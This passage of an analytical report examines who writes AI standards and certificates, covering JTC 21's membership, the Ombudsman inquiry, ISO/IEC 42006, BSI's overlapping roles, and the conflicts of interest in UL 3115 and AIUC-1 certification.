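The committee's experts are harder to scrutinize than they should be, because its online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs that expert. Anyone who wants to count the employers has to identify them from other sources.

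Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, published a count of the committee's 143 members in January 2025. It found that 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 percent of the total (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. The Observatory also counted 23 academics and 13 people from civil society, which leaves 29 members who belonged to none of these groups.

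In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission's summary, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. A self-employed consultant could easily tick "independent" on a questionnaire and appear under "consultancies" in the Observatory's count. If the Observatory had counted all 24 consultants as independent, the share of members outside companies would have been 62 percent instead of 45. So whether companies hold a majority depends on how one classifies these consultants, and the sensible way to do that would be to ask who their clients are. A questionnaire also covers only those who answer it, and people who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to respond.

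Neither set of categories counts testers separately. An expert from an audit firm might count as a consultant, one from an inspection company as industry, and one from a public laboratory as a public authority. The figures therefore don't show how many members sell tests, let alone how many work for firms that hope to become notified bodies.

Even a perfect count of members would be a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so Microsoft's four members don't have four votes. Working groups develop the wording, and one persistent expert with a ready draft may achieve more there than ten who seldom attend. But large companies can more easily afford to keep sending experts than charities can.

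EU money makes up part of the difference. The Commission pays yearly operating grants averaging €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. These grants cover all their standards work, including AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. Another programme, StandICT, has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards. That is very roughly €7,800 each, enough for some travel but hardly for years of meetings.

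Better representation also wouldn't settle whether a standards committee should be making these decisions. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. Adding a consumer expert may help with the expertise, but it is less clear that even a large and balanced group of experts would give a private committee the legitimacy to decide how much disparity between men and women the law should tolerate.

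### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Part of the dispute was about the Commission's responsibility for the standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. This was awkward because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in James Elliott Construction, in 2016, that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 the court added, in Public.Resource.Org, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there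 is an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, contains thirteen questions about how the Commission's position and these rulings fit together.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the outcome, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the Commission argued that the court's ruling gives the public no right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It also said that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

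Drawing the line at citation makes some legal sense, but it's inconvenient for anyone who wants to influence the text, because the argument over "four fifths" is over by the time the public can see the standard as law. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they can't use it to find out which companies argued for which clause.

The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups. Their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule here would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. It would presumably exclude many testers too, even though Article 31 offers participation as one way for notified bodies to comply. This is a good reason not to copy all of those rules, but it doesn't address the request for disclosure, since an expert can name an employer and stay on the committee. The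 Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied on this point at first. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had taken no position on access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness.

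Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, the standards would go through a meaningful review before approval, and the Commission was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in any procedure with such a role in carrying out EU law, and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage it.

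The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the question was whether the Commission had supervised them properly. The decision does not show that JTC 21 itself is free of problems, and the finding did not depend on whether companies or testers have too much influence.

The Commission may soon have a stronger tool than encouragement, because it has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). That regulation would be a natural place for a duty to publish each expert's employer and paying clients, which would make it possible to check whether a notified body's assessor was speaking for a developer.

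### If the Commission wrote the text itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can issue its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", as an alternative to the committee's standards. A maker that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. The 2024 text also requires a maker that doesn't follow them to justify that its own solution is at least as good, a requirement it doesn't impose for standards.

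The Act treats intervention by the Commission as a fallback. A recital in the 2024 text, reproduced by Springlex, allows it when, for example, standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights, don't comply with the Commission's request, or arrive late. If a standard is late because the subject is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before intervening.

The case for the Commission issuing common specifications more freely is strongest for clauses like the four-fifths rule, where the hard part is deciding how much unfairness or risk the public should accept. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and citizens can challenge its decisions more easily than those of a private committee. It could still ask testers which measurements are reliable and what they cost, without letting them draft the specifications. Common specifications would also deal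 with the problem in Article 43, because makers of biometric systems can apply them where standards are missing and so avoid using a notified body. A Commission ready to publish its own text would also remove any hope testers might have of profiting from delay.

However, the Commission would need people who could write the text. It told the Ombudsman that its own AI staff, with support from its research centre, had the expertise to review the standards, but reviewing is considerably easier than writing. A dozen officials could see that the drafts didn't fit together, but they might not be able to work out how to test face recognition under bad lighting. They would have to get much of that knowledge from the same companies and laboratories that already send experts to JTC 21, possibly in private meetings without any consumer organisation present. A committee at least makes those experts argue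 with one another, and its rules give opponents a chance to comment.

The Commission prefers the committee for now. In February 2026 it said it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. As a middle course, JTC 21 could write the measurement methods, including how many photographs a face recognition test needs, while the Commission set the thresholds for passing, such as how many errors are allowed. Testers would then keep their influence over the part they know best but have less say over how easy the tests are to pass.

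## The international standard for companies that audit AI management

JTC 21 can also adopt existing international standards. In August 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), published a draft that would turn one of them, ISO/IEC 42006, into a European standard. The standard comes from SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee for AI, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. By autumn 2025, SC 42 had 49 voting countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

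ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for companies that certify how other organisations manage AI. These companies certify against ISO/IEC 42001, another SC 42 standard, published in December 2023. They have an unusually direct interest in 42006 because its requirements affect who can compete with them and how much work each certificate takes.

### What a 42001 certificate covers

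A 42001 certificate covers an organisation's "AI management system". ISO/IEC (2025) define this as the parts of an organisation that establish "policies and objectives, as well as processes to achieve those objectives" when it provides, develops or uses AI. The term doesn't refer to software. At the company that makes the hiring program, the system would include who is responsible for bias, when staff have to test the program, and what they do about complaints.

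The German certifier DEKRA outlines a typical audit in a description of its own service, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*. The auditors first review the organisation's documents, then visit to check whether it follows them in practice. If it does, they issue a certificate for up to three years and return for two surveillance audits in that time.

At the hiring company, auditors might ask for the policy on bias, the latest test results and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed them. If the policy requires a test before every release and the company skipped one, the auditors would object. But suppose the company ran all its tests, found that women pass at 70 percent of the men's rate, and recorded its reasons for accepting this. The auditors could well conclude that the management system was working.

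The certificate is therefore only indirect evidence that the program is fair or accurate. It doesn't show that anyone outside the company has run the program. Two makers with very different ideas of an acceptable gap between men and women could both get a certificate. A certificate may cover only some of a company's AI systems, so an employer should check that it covers the hiring program. ISO/IEC point to other standards for certifying the product itself and for marks of conformity.

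Certifying a company's management has one advantage over testing its product. A bias test applies to one version of the program, and the maker may release another next month. A company that reliably tests each release and acts on the results is more likely to catch a problem in the new version.

### What 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, whether for quality, information security or AI. It makes them responsible for their own impartiality and forbids them to let commercial or financial pressure compromise it. NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, reviews their paperwork using a form, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), that quotes these clauses next to the additional ones from 42006.

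The additions cover auditors' competence, impartiality, insurance, audit time and records. Most of them protect clients and also burden at least some competitors.

The final draft, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated early that year, sets out its competence requirements mainly in a table. The table covers six kinds of knowledge, such as AI methods, AI law and the client's line of business, and three jobs: planning the audit, carrying it out and reviewing the result. For 16 of the 18 combinations, the certifier must define how much its people need to know. A team can pool its knowledge, so no single person has to know everything.

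The hiring company clearly benefits if its auditors understand how a program can learn bias from old hiring decisions. The table isn't much of a barrier to new certifiers, since a small firm could define modest criteria and bring in outside experts. But a certifier that sets its own criteria can also set them too low, and clients then depend on the accreditor to object. Another clause covers how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Such requirements tend to favour established firms, whose auditors can cite past audits.

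To keep certifiers impartial, the draft bars them from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. NABCB's checklist has the same ban. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call them "inspections". An auditor may tell the hiring company that its tests leave out older applicants, but may not recommend a specific solution.

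These rules mainly protect people who rely on the certificates, because an auditor who had designed a company's bias policy would be reluctant to fail it. An accountancy firm with a large consulting business must choose whether to advise or certify each client, while a competitor that only certifies gives up nothing. Certifiers may teach public training courses using only generic, publicly available information, which benefits those that sell courses. The draft lists examples of activities that do and don't create a conflict of interest, but neither list includes helping to write standards.

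The insurance clause is a more obvious barrier to entry. A certifier must have insurance, or some equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. A firm of three auditors would need far more cover to certify a large bank than to certify a start-up, and might not be able to afford it. In return, the bank has a better chance of recovering its losses if the certifier is careless. The clause does much less for job applicants whom a certified company's software treats unfairly because, according to a note, the clause doesn't concern product liability.

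Fourteen of the standard's 31 pages cover audit time, five with binding rules and nine with worked examples. The headings of an earlier draft suggest that the certifier counts the people at the client who are involved in the life cycle of its AI systems, calculates a baseline number of auditor days, and adjusts it for other factors.

A minimum number of days makes it harder to sell cut-price audits like those in Gujarat, but it also guarantees certifiers a minimum amount of work. Suppose the rules require at least six days to audit the hiring company, and auditors charge $1,500 a day. The audit then costs at least $9,000, even if a rival with better software could do the same checks in two days for $3,000. Unless the rules allow a large enough deviation from the six-day baseline, the client can't benefit from the rival's efficiency.

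This rule makes certificates more expensive but doesn't really raise the cost of entering the market. Newcomers might even welcome it, because it prevents established certifiers from driving them out with short, cheap audits.

The requirements on records are brief. The clause on client records shares a page with seven other headings, so most of the detail presumably comes from 17021-1. Record-keeping probably gives clients more for their money than any other requirement in the standard. It costs little compared with insurance or extra audit days, and it lets an accreditor check afterwards who did an audit and what they found.

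### Whether certifiers have to comply

ISO standards are voluntary, so a firm can sell 42001 certificates without following 42006. But it would struggle to get accredited, because accreditors can use 42006 as their criteria. A copy of 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025), a small fraction of the cost of meeting its requirements.

The British Standards Institution makes a stronger claim. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), its sales page for the British edition, says that audit and certification firms must now comply with the standard to provide 42001 "accreditation". This confuses certification with accreditation, which certifiers need only if they want their certificates to carry that extra assurance. A buyer who wants the protection of 42006 therefore has to ask whether the certifier is accredited for this particular standard.

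### How far ISO's drafting rules restrain testers

ISO issues no certificates and, according to its guide for standards writers, has no plans to set up certification schemes like those that IEC runs. The guide also quotes the clause of the ISO/IEC Directives that requires documents with requirements for products, systems or organisations to be "written in accordance with" the neutrality principle, which leaves open who does the checking. ISO and IEC kept the principle when they revised their own drafting guide in February 2026.

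A company can therefore assess itself against 42001, and the standard can't require it to buy a certificate. If certifiers dominated the group that revises 42001, they could not require that outside auditors do a yearly review of the company's bias tests. But they could propose that the reviewer be someone who did not develop the system. In a large company, a colleague from another department could do the review, but a start-up with four developers would probably have to hire somebody.

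Under a related rule, a product standard may not make conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001. Without this rule, a committee could create demand for certificates by requiring every maker of hiring software to meet ISO 9001. The rule refers to quality management, so whether it also applies to 42001 is debatable.

ISO allows ISO/IEC 42006 to apply only to independent certifiers, despite the neutrality principle, because the standard keeps the rules for assessment in a separate document, as ISO's "separation principle" requires. Neutrality still applies to the certifiers themselves, in that 42006 doesn't require them to have an accreditor check them.

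The more important restriction is that a committee writing such a document may copy passages from the general standards for certifiers but "shall not delete, change or interpret them". CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, and its IEC counterpart decide on any request for a deletion, change or addition. SC 42 therefore can't weaken 17021-1 on its own or freely add to it. This is a good safeguard against certifiers who want weaker requirements. It may be less useful against the problem Leland found in licensed professions, where standards were set too high. CASCO can refuse an excessive requirement, and the guide lists avoiding barriers to trade as one aim of its oversight. But an extra auditor day or a stricter insurance clause can be consistent with the general standard and still keep out cheaper competitors.

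Neutrality also has nothing to do with the choice of test method. Arnault Ioualalen edits ISO/IEC 24029, SC 42's series on checking the robustness of AI, and heads Numalis, a French company that sells software for such checks. His speaker's biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists both roles. Numalis uses formal methods, or mathematical proof. To test the melanoma program, a laboratory could try a thousand darker and lighter versions of a photograph and see whether the answer changes. A formal method would instead try to prove that no brightness change within a certain range can turn "melanoma" into "no melanoma".

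A standard that describes how to use formal methods benefits companies that sell them. The neutrality principle doesn't prevent this, since a maker, a buyer and an independent laboratory could all buy the same software. But rivals can develop their own tools, which they could not do if the standard named a secret set of test photographs. And probably few people who know these methods well enough to edit the standard have no connection to a company that uses them. None of this is evidence that Ioualalen slanted the text, which other experts and national bodies also had to approve.

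### Who wrote 42006

Susanne Kuch of Germany was in charge of the draft of 42006 as its project editor, and SC 42 reappointed her in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Kuch works for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, which checks certifiers and doesn't compete with them for clients. She also co-wrote the paper on assessment under the AI Act mentioned in section 1.

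This looks like a good way to get testers' knowledge without most of the conflict. An accreditor sees many certifiers at work and learns where they cut corners, but doesn't itself sell audits of AI management. It still has some financial interest, because accreditors charge certifiers for assessments and a new standard gives them something new to assess. Accreditors may also prefer detailed rules that are easy to check, even where these make audits more expensive. Kuch is now leading the work on ISO/IEC 42007, guidance for people who design certification schemes for AI systems, which DAkkS expects to appear in late 2027.

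An editor records what the working group decides, so the group's other members matter too. SC 42's list of editors and convenors gives their countries but not their employers, much like JTC 21's online platform, so it doesn't show how many of the people who drafted rules for certifiers worked for a certifier.

A little more is known about the British side. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), an article from the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, names two members of BSI's committee on AI: Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, and Sam De Silva, a partner at the law firm CMS. Neither organisation is a certifier, but many of ICAEW's members work for accountancy firms, and BSI says the largest of these are preparing to sell AI audits. Rather than promote such audits, though, Mallowah warned that people sometimes assume 42006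 covers every kind of AI audit, when it applies only to audits against 42001.

### BSI as standards body and certifier

BSI has more roles here than any other organization. As the British government's appointed national standards body, it convened the British experts who worked on 42006, and it publishes and sells the British edition. It also sells certification to 42001, and had already certified KPMG Australia and others when 42006 came out.

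When it announced the new standard, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers with radically different levels of assessment. It also mentioned its own certification work and said the big accountancy firms were following its example. Four months later, BSI announced that it was the first certifier accredited for 42001 by UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service. It also had Dutch accreditation. BSI repeated the phrase "wild west" in this second announcement, published by ITWeb as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). A potential customer who read both announcements would learn that many AI auditors can't be trusted, that there is now a standard to identify the good ones, and that BSI is one of them.

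BSI has a reasonable defence. It says that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence. If that is right, someone had to set minimum requirements, which BSI must also meet. BSI also could not have written 42006 alone, since the United Kingdom has one vote among SC 42's 49 voting members and the editor was German.

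BSI doesn't seem to have gained much of a head start either. Anyone could buy the final draft from February 2025, five months before publication (ISO/IEC, 2025). Rivals also certify against the same text. In February 2026, three months after BSI's announcement, another certifier, DQS (2026), announced that an American accreditor had accredited it for 42001.

Some evidence suggests that the British delegation does not support new standards just because BSI could sell them. At its October 2024 meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 considered six requests to hold a ballot on a new standard or technical specification. The United Kingdom objected to four of them, including one on assessing the reliability of AI systems, which testers could presumably have used. The sample is small, and none of the six requests concerned requirements for certifiers, where BSI's interest would be strongest.

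The BSI group has separate companies for standards and certification, which should make it easier to keep people who sell certificates away from drafting standards. But the two companies share an owner and a name, and the July announcement promoted the work of both. UKAS accreditation covers how BSI certifies its clients, so it doesn't show whether BSI runs its standards committees impartially.

BSI may benefit mainly from customers assuming that a certificate from the organisation that publishes the standard is more authoritative, even though a certificate from DQS is based on the same requirements. This benefit would not depend on the wording of any clause, so voting rules and neutrality principles can do little to prevent it.

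The AI Act could make BSI's position more delicate. BSI has applied to become a notified body, and it also represents the United Kingdom in CEN and CENELEC. A notified body that wants to influence the harmonised standards works through its national standards body, and BSI's notified body and the UK's national standards body would belong to the same group.

### The split in Spain

Spain used to have a similar arrangement, in which an association called AENOR both developed Spanish standards and certified companies. The two activities were separated in 2017. A non-profit association, UNE, took over the standards and now represents Spain at ISO, while AENOR became a certification company. Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety tester, has since split into several bodies too.

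A split on the Spanish model would change less at BSI than one might expect, because its two activities are already in separate companies. It would help most if the certification business also had to give up the BSI name, which makes its certificates seem more official than others. In Spain, the certifier, AENOR, kept the old name. UNE also initially owned AENOR, so it still had a financial interest in how many certificates AENOR sold. A complete separation would also require different owners.

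Even if AENOR and BSI were independent, they could still send experts to SC 42 through their national standards bodies, as DQS can, and argue for a longer minimum audit. Those who pay for the audits, such as the maker of the hiring program, have the best reason to resist. For a clause like the one on audit time, whether enough of them are on the committee probably matters more than whether the national standards body also owns a certifier.

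## AI certificates written by the companies that issue them

A company can write its own requirements for AI products and start certifying against them without waiting for a committee, as two American companies did in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched requirements for AI agents in July. Agents are AI systems that act on their own, for example by answering a customer's complaint and paying a refund. UL Solutions, the testing business that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, published requirements for AI-based products in October. Each company also decides who gets its certificate.

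### What UL checks

UL's document, UL 3115, applies to almost any product that contains AI, and makers can use it alongside the product's ordinary safety standards. UL Solutions (2025) announced that it would assess robustness, reliability, privacy, fairness and security, among other things. The document also covers how a maker collects data, keeps records, updates the product and lets people oversee it, according to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics for a whole organisation, while UL assesses one product. A product that meets the requirements may carry the UL Mark.

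The first two certificates came in March 2026, less than five months after publication. One went to Qcells for an agent that forecasts power supply and demand at data centres and coordinates on-site equipment. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which runs cooling and other building systems. UL Solutions (2026) announced that "comprehensive assessments confirmed the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability" of both.

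UL apparently hadn't run the software, though a building manager who read this would probably assume it had. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview published two months later, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said UL was delivering these services "entirely through document review" and doing no physical testing. Customers send in documents that show how they built their systems. Later in the interview, Slone said "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with his first statement. Perhaps he meant that UL reviews the results of tests its customers ran.

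Reviewing documents can still be useful. If a maker of energy software had never tested its forecasts against a heatwave, a good reviewer would notice the gap. But if the maker had run that test, got a bad result and left it out of the file, the reviewer would be unlikely to find out. The false readings in Gujarat were discovered only because somebody went back to the factories and measured again.

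Slone is more careful than the March announcement about what a certificate means. The certificate applies to a specific version and use at a particular time, and doesn't imply that the product is free of risk. UL also plans to monitor certified products and recertify them.

UL sells training and advice on AI as well as certificates. On its website, UL states that it can't provide consultancy to medical device makers for whom it acts as a notified body. Its page on AI services advertises both advice and certification without a similar notice. UL may well keep the two separate in practice, but an AI customer can't tell from the page whether it does.

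### Why UL 3115 is an outline and not a standard

UL calls the document an "outline of investigation", its term for requirements it writes for new technologies that have no established UL Standard. UL's *Product Glossary* states that outlines "are not consensus documents" and that their content and copyright belong to UL LLC, the testing company. A UL Standard, by contrast, must go through a consensus process that involves outside interests.

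Slone justifies the format by saying that UL can update an outline quickly and AI changes fast. This is reasonable, since an ISO committee may take three years over a standard, and a three-year-old text about AI would miss most of what agents now do. But the need for speed doesn't explain why outsiders should have no say. UL could, for instance, give building operators and rival laboratories four weeks to comment on each new version and publish its answers.

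Slone says that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL Standard. Makers, users and competing testers could then take part in writing it. A rival laboratory might propose disconnecting a building's temperature sensors to check whether the software alerts the operator. If the others agreed, UL could no longer certify such a product from its paperwork alone. The text would also take longer to change.

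UL would keep some control even then. According to the glossary, only UL can give official interpretations of a UL Standard, and nobody can appeal them. UL can also issue "certification requirement decisions", which don't need consensus. If the new standard required makers to "assess the loss of sensor data", UL might still decide whether a written analysis was enough.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, involves much more testing. The company calls it a "private assurance standard" in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC-1's requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

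AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The controls limit which tools the agent can use and how much or how often it can pay, and they require a record of what it does. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional extra. A tester then tries to make the agent break its limits, for instance by asking for a refund it has no authority to pay.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess companies against AIUC-1. AIUC's staff compare the client's practices with the requirements, help the client fix any gaps, and then attack the agent with simulated threats. Schellman then audits the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit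 takes place once a year.

Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant. But AIUC helps clients fix their agents and then tests the same agents itself. ISO/IEC 42006 bars the certifiers it covers from doing both, but it doesn't apply to AIUC-1. A buyer may care more about getting a safer agent than about who repaired it, but AIUC's testers still have to judge repairs that their own colleagues recommended.

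AIUC created work for itself when it wrote the requirement for quarterly tests, because it also carries them out. The tests are well justified, since new attacks on agents appear all the time and makers often change the underlying model. Four tests a year may well be the right number, but nobody who has to pay for them had a vote on it.

AIUC consulted widely. Sensiba, a second audit firm with provisional accreditation, reports that AIUC developed the text with MITRE (an American non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that more than 250 security leaders support it. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that John Bautista, a partner at the law firm Orrick, also helped. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist says the company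 met more than 500 people from businesses that use agents. This is a strength, because buyers have good reason to want strict tests but rarely have time to sit on standards committees.

These contributors can advise AIUC but apparently can't outvote it. Kvist says most topics caused little argument. The main exception was harm to society, for example whether to check that a product can't help people launch large cyberattacks. Many buyers don't worry about that, and Kvist says AIUC had to make "judgment calls" about what would best serve adoption. It kept such checks in, which suggests that a private author can sometimes be stricter than its customers want, though AIUC could remove them next quarter.

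One client is ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents that talk to customers by phone. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and in February 2026 it announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on the certificate (ElevenLabs, 2026). ElevenLabs also says that another company, which built an agent for property enquiries on its platform, got its own certificate in four weeks.

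### The comparison with credit ratings

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sets out the main criticisms in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors, a job that national accreditation bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

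Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a client decides which of its products to submit. It could certify a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that pays refunds. AIUC has, however, proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board. The client also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. Zeltser saw the same pressure damage the credibility of SOC 2, the accountants' report on security that AIUC-1 partly imitates.

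Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Investors rely on the rating, but the agency's income comes from the borrower, who wants a high one. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that AIUC used Moody's ratings as one of its models.

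AIUC differs from the rating agencies in two ways. A borrower who disliked one agency's rating could try another, but a client who fails AIUC's test can't get an AIUC-1 certificate elsewhere. AIUC's reports also tell buyers more than a rating does. Kvist says the text is often about disclosure, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide whether an agent is good enough for them. In this respect AIUC is less like Lizzeri's certifier, which did best by revealing only whether quality was above a minimum. But AIUC still has an incentive to please paying clients, and a single certifier can do that by making the test easier for everyone.

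### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders answer that insurance protects them from this temptation. An insurer that demands too much can't sell its policies, they say, but it doesn't want lax rules either, because it has to pay for the accidents. "They're the ones paying", co-founder Rajiv Dattani says in the podcast. The founders point to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia, which inspected houses because it paid when they burned down.

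Whether this works for AIUC depends on how much of the losses AIUC itself bears. Suppose that 100 companies make agents and that, as in the melanoma example, 30 would pass a strict test and 90 an easy one. AIUC earns $40,000 a year from each certificate after its costs. Every certified company buys insurance, and the premiums exactly cover the losses that insurers expect under the strict test. Under the easy test, the average company causes $40,000 a year in losses beyond what its premium covers. (All these figures are invented.)

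With the strict test, AIUC earns 30 × $40,000 = $1.2 million. With the easy test, it earns 90 × $40,000 = $3.6 million in fees, and the extra losses also come to 90 × $40,000 = $3.6 million. If AIUC bears a share s of those losses, the easy test leaves it with

$3.6 million × (1 − s).

If AIUC bears all the extra losses, it makes nothing from the easy test, and the founders are right. If it bears 10 percent, it keeps $3.24 million, far more than it would earn from the strict test. The strict test is more profitable only if AIUC bears more than two thirds of the extra losses.

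The result is worse for the founders if some clients want only the certificate. If half of the 90 companies buy insurance, the extra losses fall to $1.8 million. Even if AIUC paid all of them, it would keep $1.8 million, so the easy test would still be more profitable.

AIUC's share of the losses doesn't appear to be public, but the evidence suggests that other companies carry most of the risk. The policies cover losses of up to $50 million, and AIUC says that "the world's most trusted insurers" back them, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. TBPN Digest also reports that traditional insurers stand behind the ElevenLabs policy. The description of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, mentions insurance through the Lloyd's of London market. AIUC had raised only $15 million when it launched, so it could not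 have paid a $50 million claim alone. It has since raised another $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*), but one such claim would still use up nearly all the money from both rounds.

The same podcast description says that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". That would be true if AIUC had agreed to pay a substantial part of each claim, or if its commission fell when claims rose. Without such terms, the losses from a lax test fall mainly on the insurers at Lloyd's or elsewhere. AIUC could have explained this in its statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board, which discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance but doesn't mention insurance.

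The founders' argument is stronger if it relies on the outside insurers to keep AIUC honest. These insurers have money at stake and no certificates to sell, and if they stopped offering cover, AIUC would lose one of its main selling points. A start-up that hopes to insure agents for decades would be foolish to risk losing that cover for a few years of extra fees. My invented figures leave out this future business, which could be worth more to AIUC than all its present income.

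But insurers can only react to a lax test if they notice it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that data on how often AI causes losses, and how large those losses are, are missing. Dattani proposes letting insurers put AIUC's test results into their pricing models. This would give them some data, but they would be relying on AIUC's tests to find out whether those tests are any good.

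If insurers did notice, they might raise their premiums. That would encourage companies to make safer agents, since the safer ones could get a discount. It would also mean that clients, not AIUC, paid for the lax test.

Insurers could also suffer many losses at once. If AIUC's tests miss one way of tricking agents into paying refunds, all 90 certified companies may have the same weakness, and a criminal who finds that weakness can exploit it at each of them. AIUC itself warns in its submission that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

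Some harms would cost the insurers nothing. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. If an agent politely gave worse service to customers with a foreign accent, there might never be a claim. Insurance gives nobody a reason to keep requirements strict for harms the policies don't cover, or for losses from a disaster above the $50 million limit.

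AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a stronger form of the arrangement for the developers of the most advanced AI. It would make liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they assess risk. An insurer would then have good reason to choose the tester itself and to replace one that missed too much. AIUC could run the same tests as now, but it would work for the insurer that pays the claims.

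### Whether a rival could issue the same certificate

Competition could limit some of these problems, as it does in Lizzeri's model, if other testers could offer a cheaper or more revealing check against the same requirements. UL owns the text of UL 3115, but copyright protects wording more than it protects a way of testing, so a rival laboratory might be able to assess products against the outline. The rival couldn't award the UL Mark, however, and would have to follow any changes UL chose to make to the text.

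AIUC-1 is easier to use, because AIUC publishes its requirements and controls in a registry. AIUC also lets Schellman and Sensiba compete for audits, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate. But audit firms need AIUC's accreditation, and under the current model only AIUC runs the technical tests and makes the final decision. A laboratory with better attacks on refund agents can't replace AIUC's tests with its own. It could write a competing standard, but it would then have to persuade buyers and insurers to accept another unfamiliar one.

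No regulator or committee has to approve either text, so the main check on both issuers is that buyers can ignore the certificates. That check is real while the certificates are voluntary, but it would become much weaker if large companies began to demand one of the certificates from every supplier, as many already do with SOC 2.

### Whether certified products fail less often

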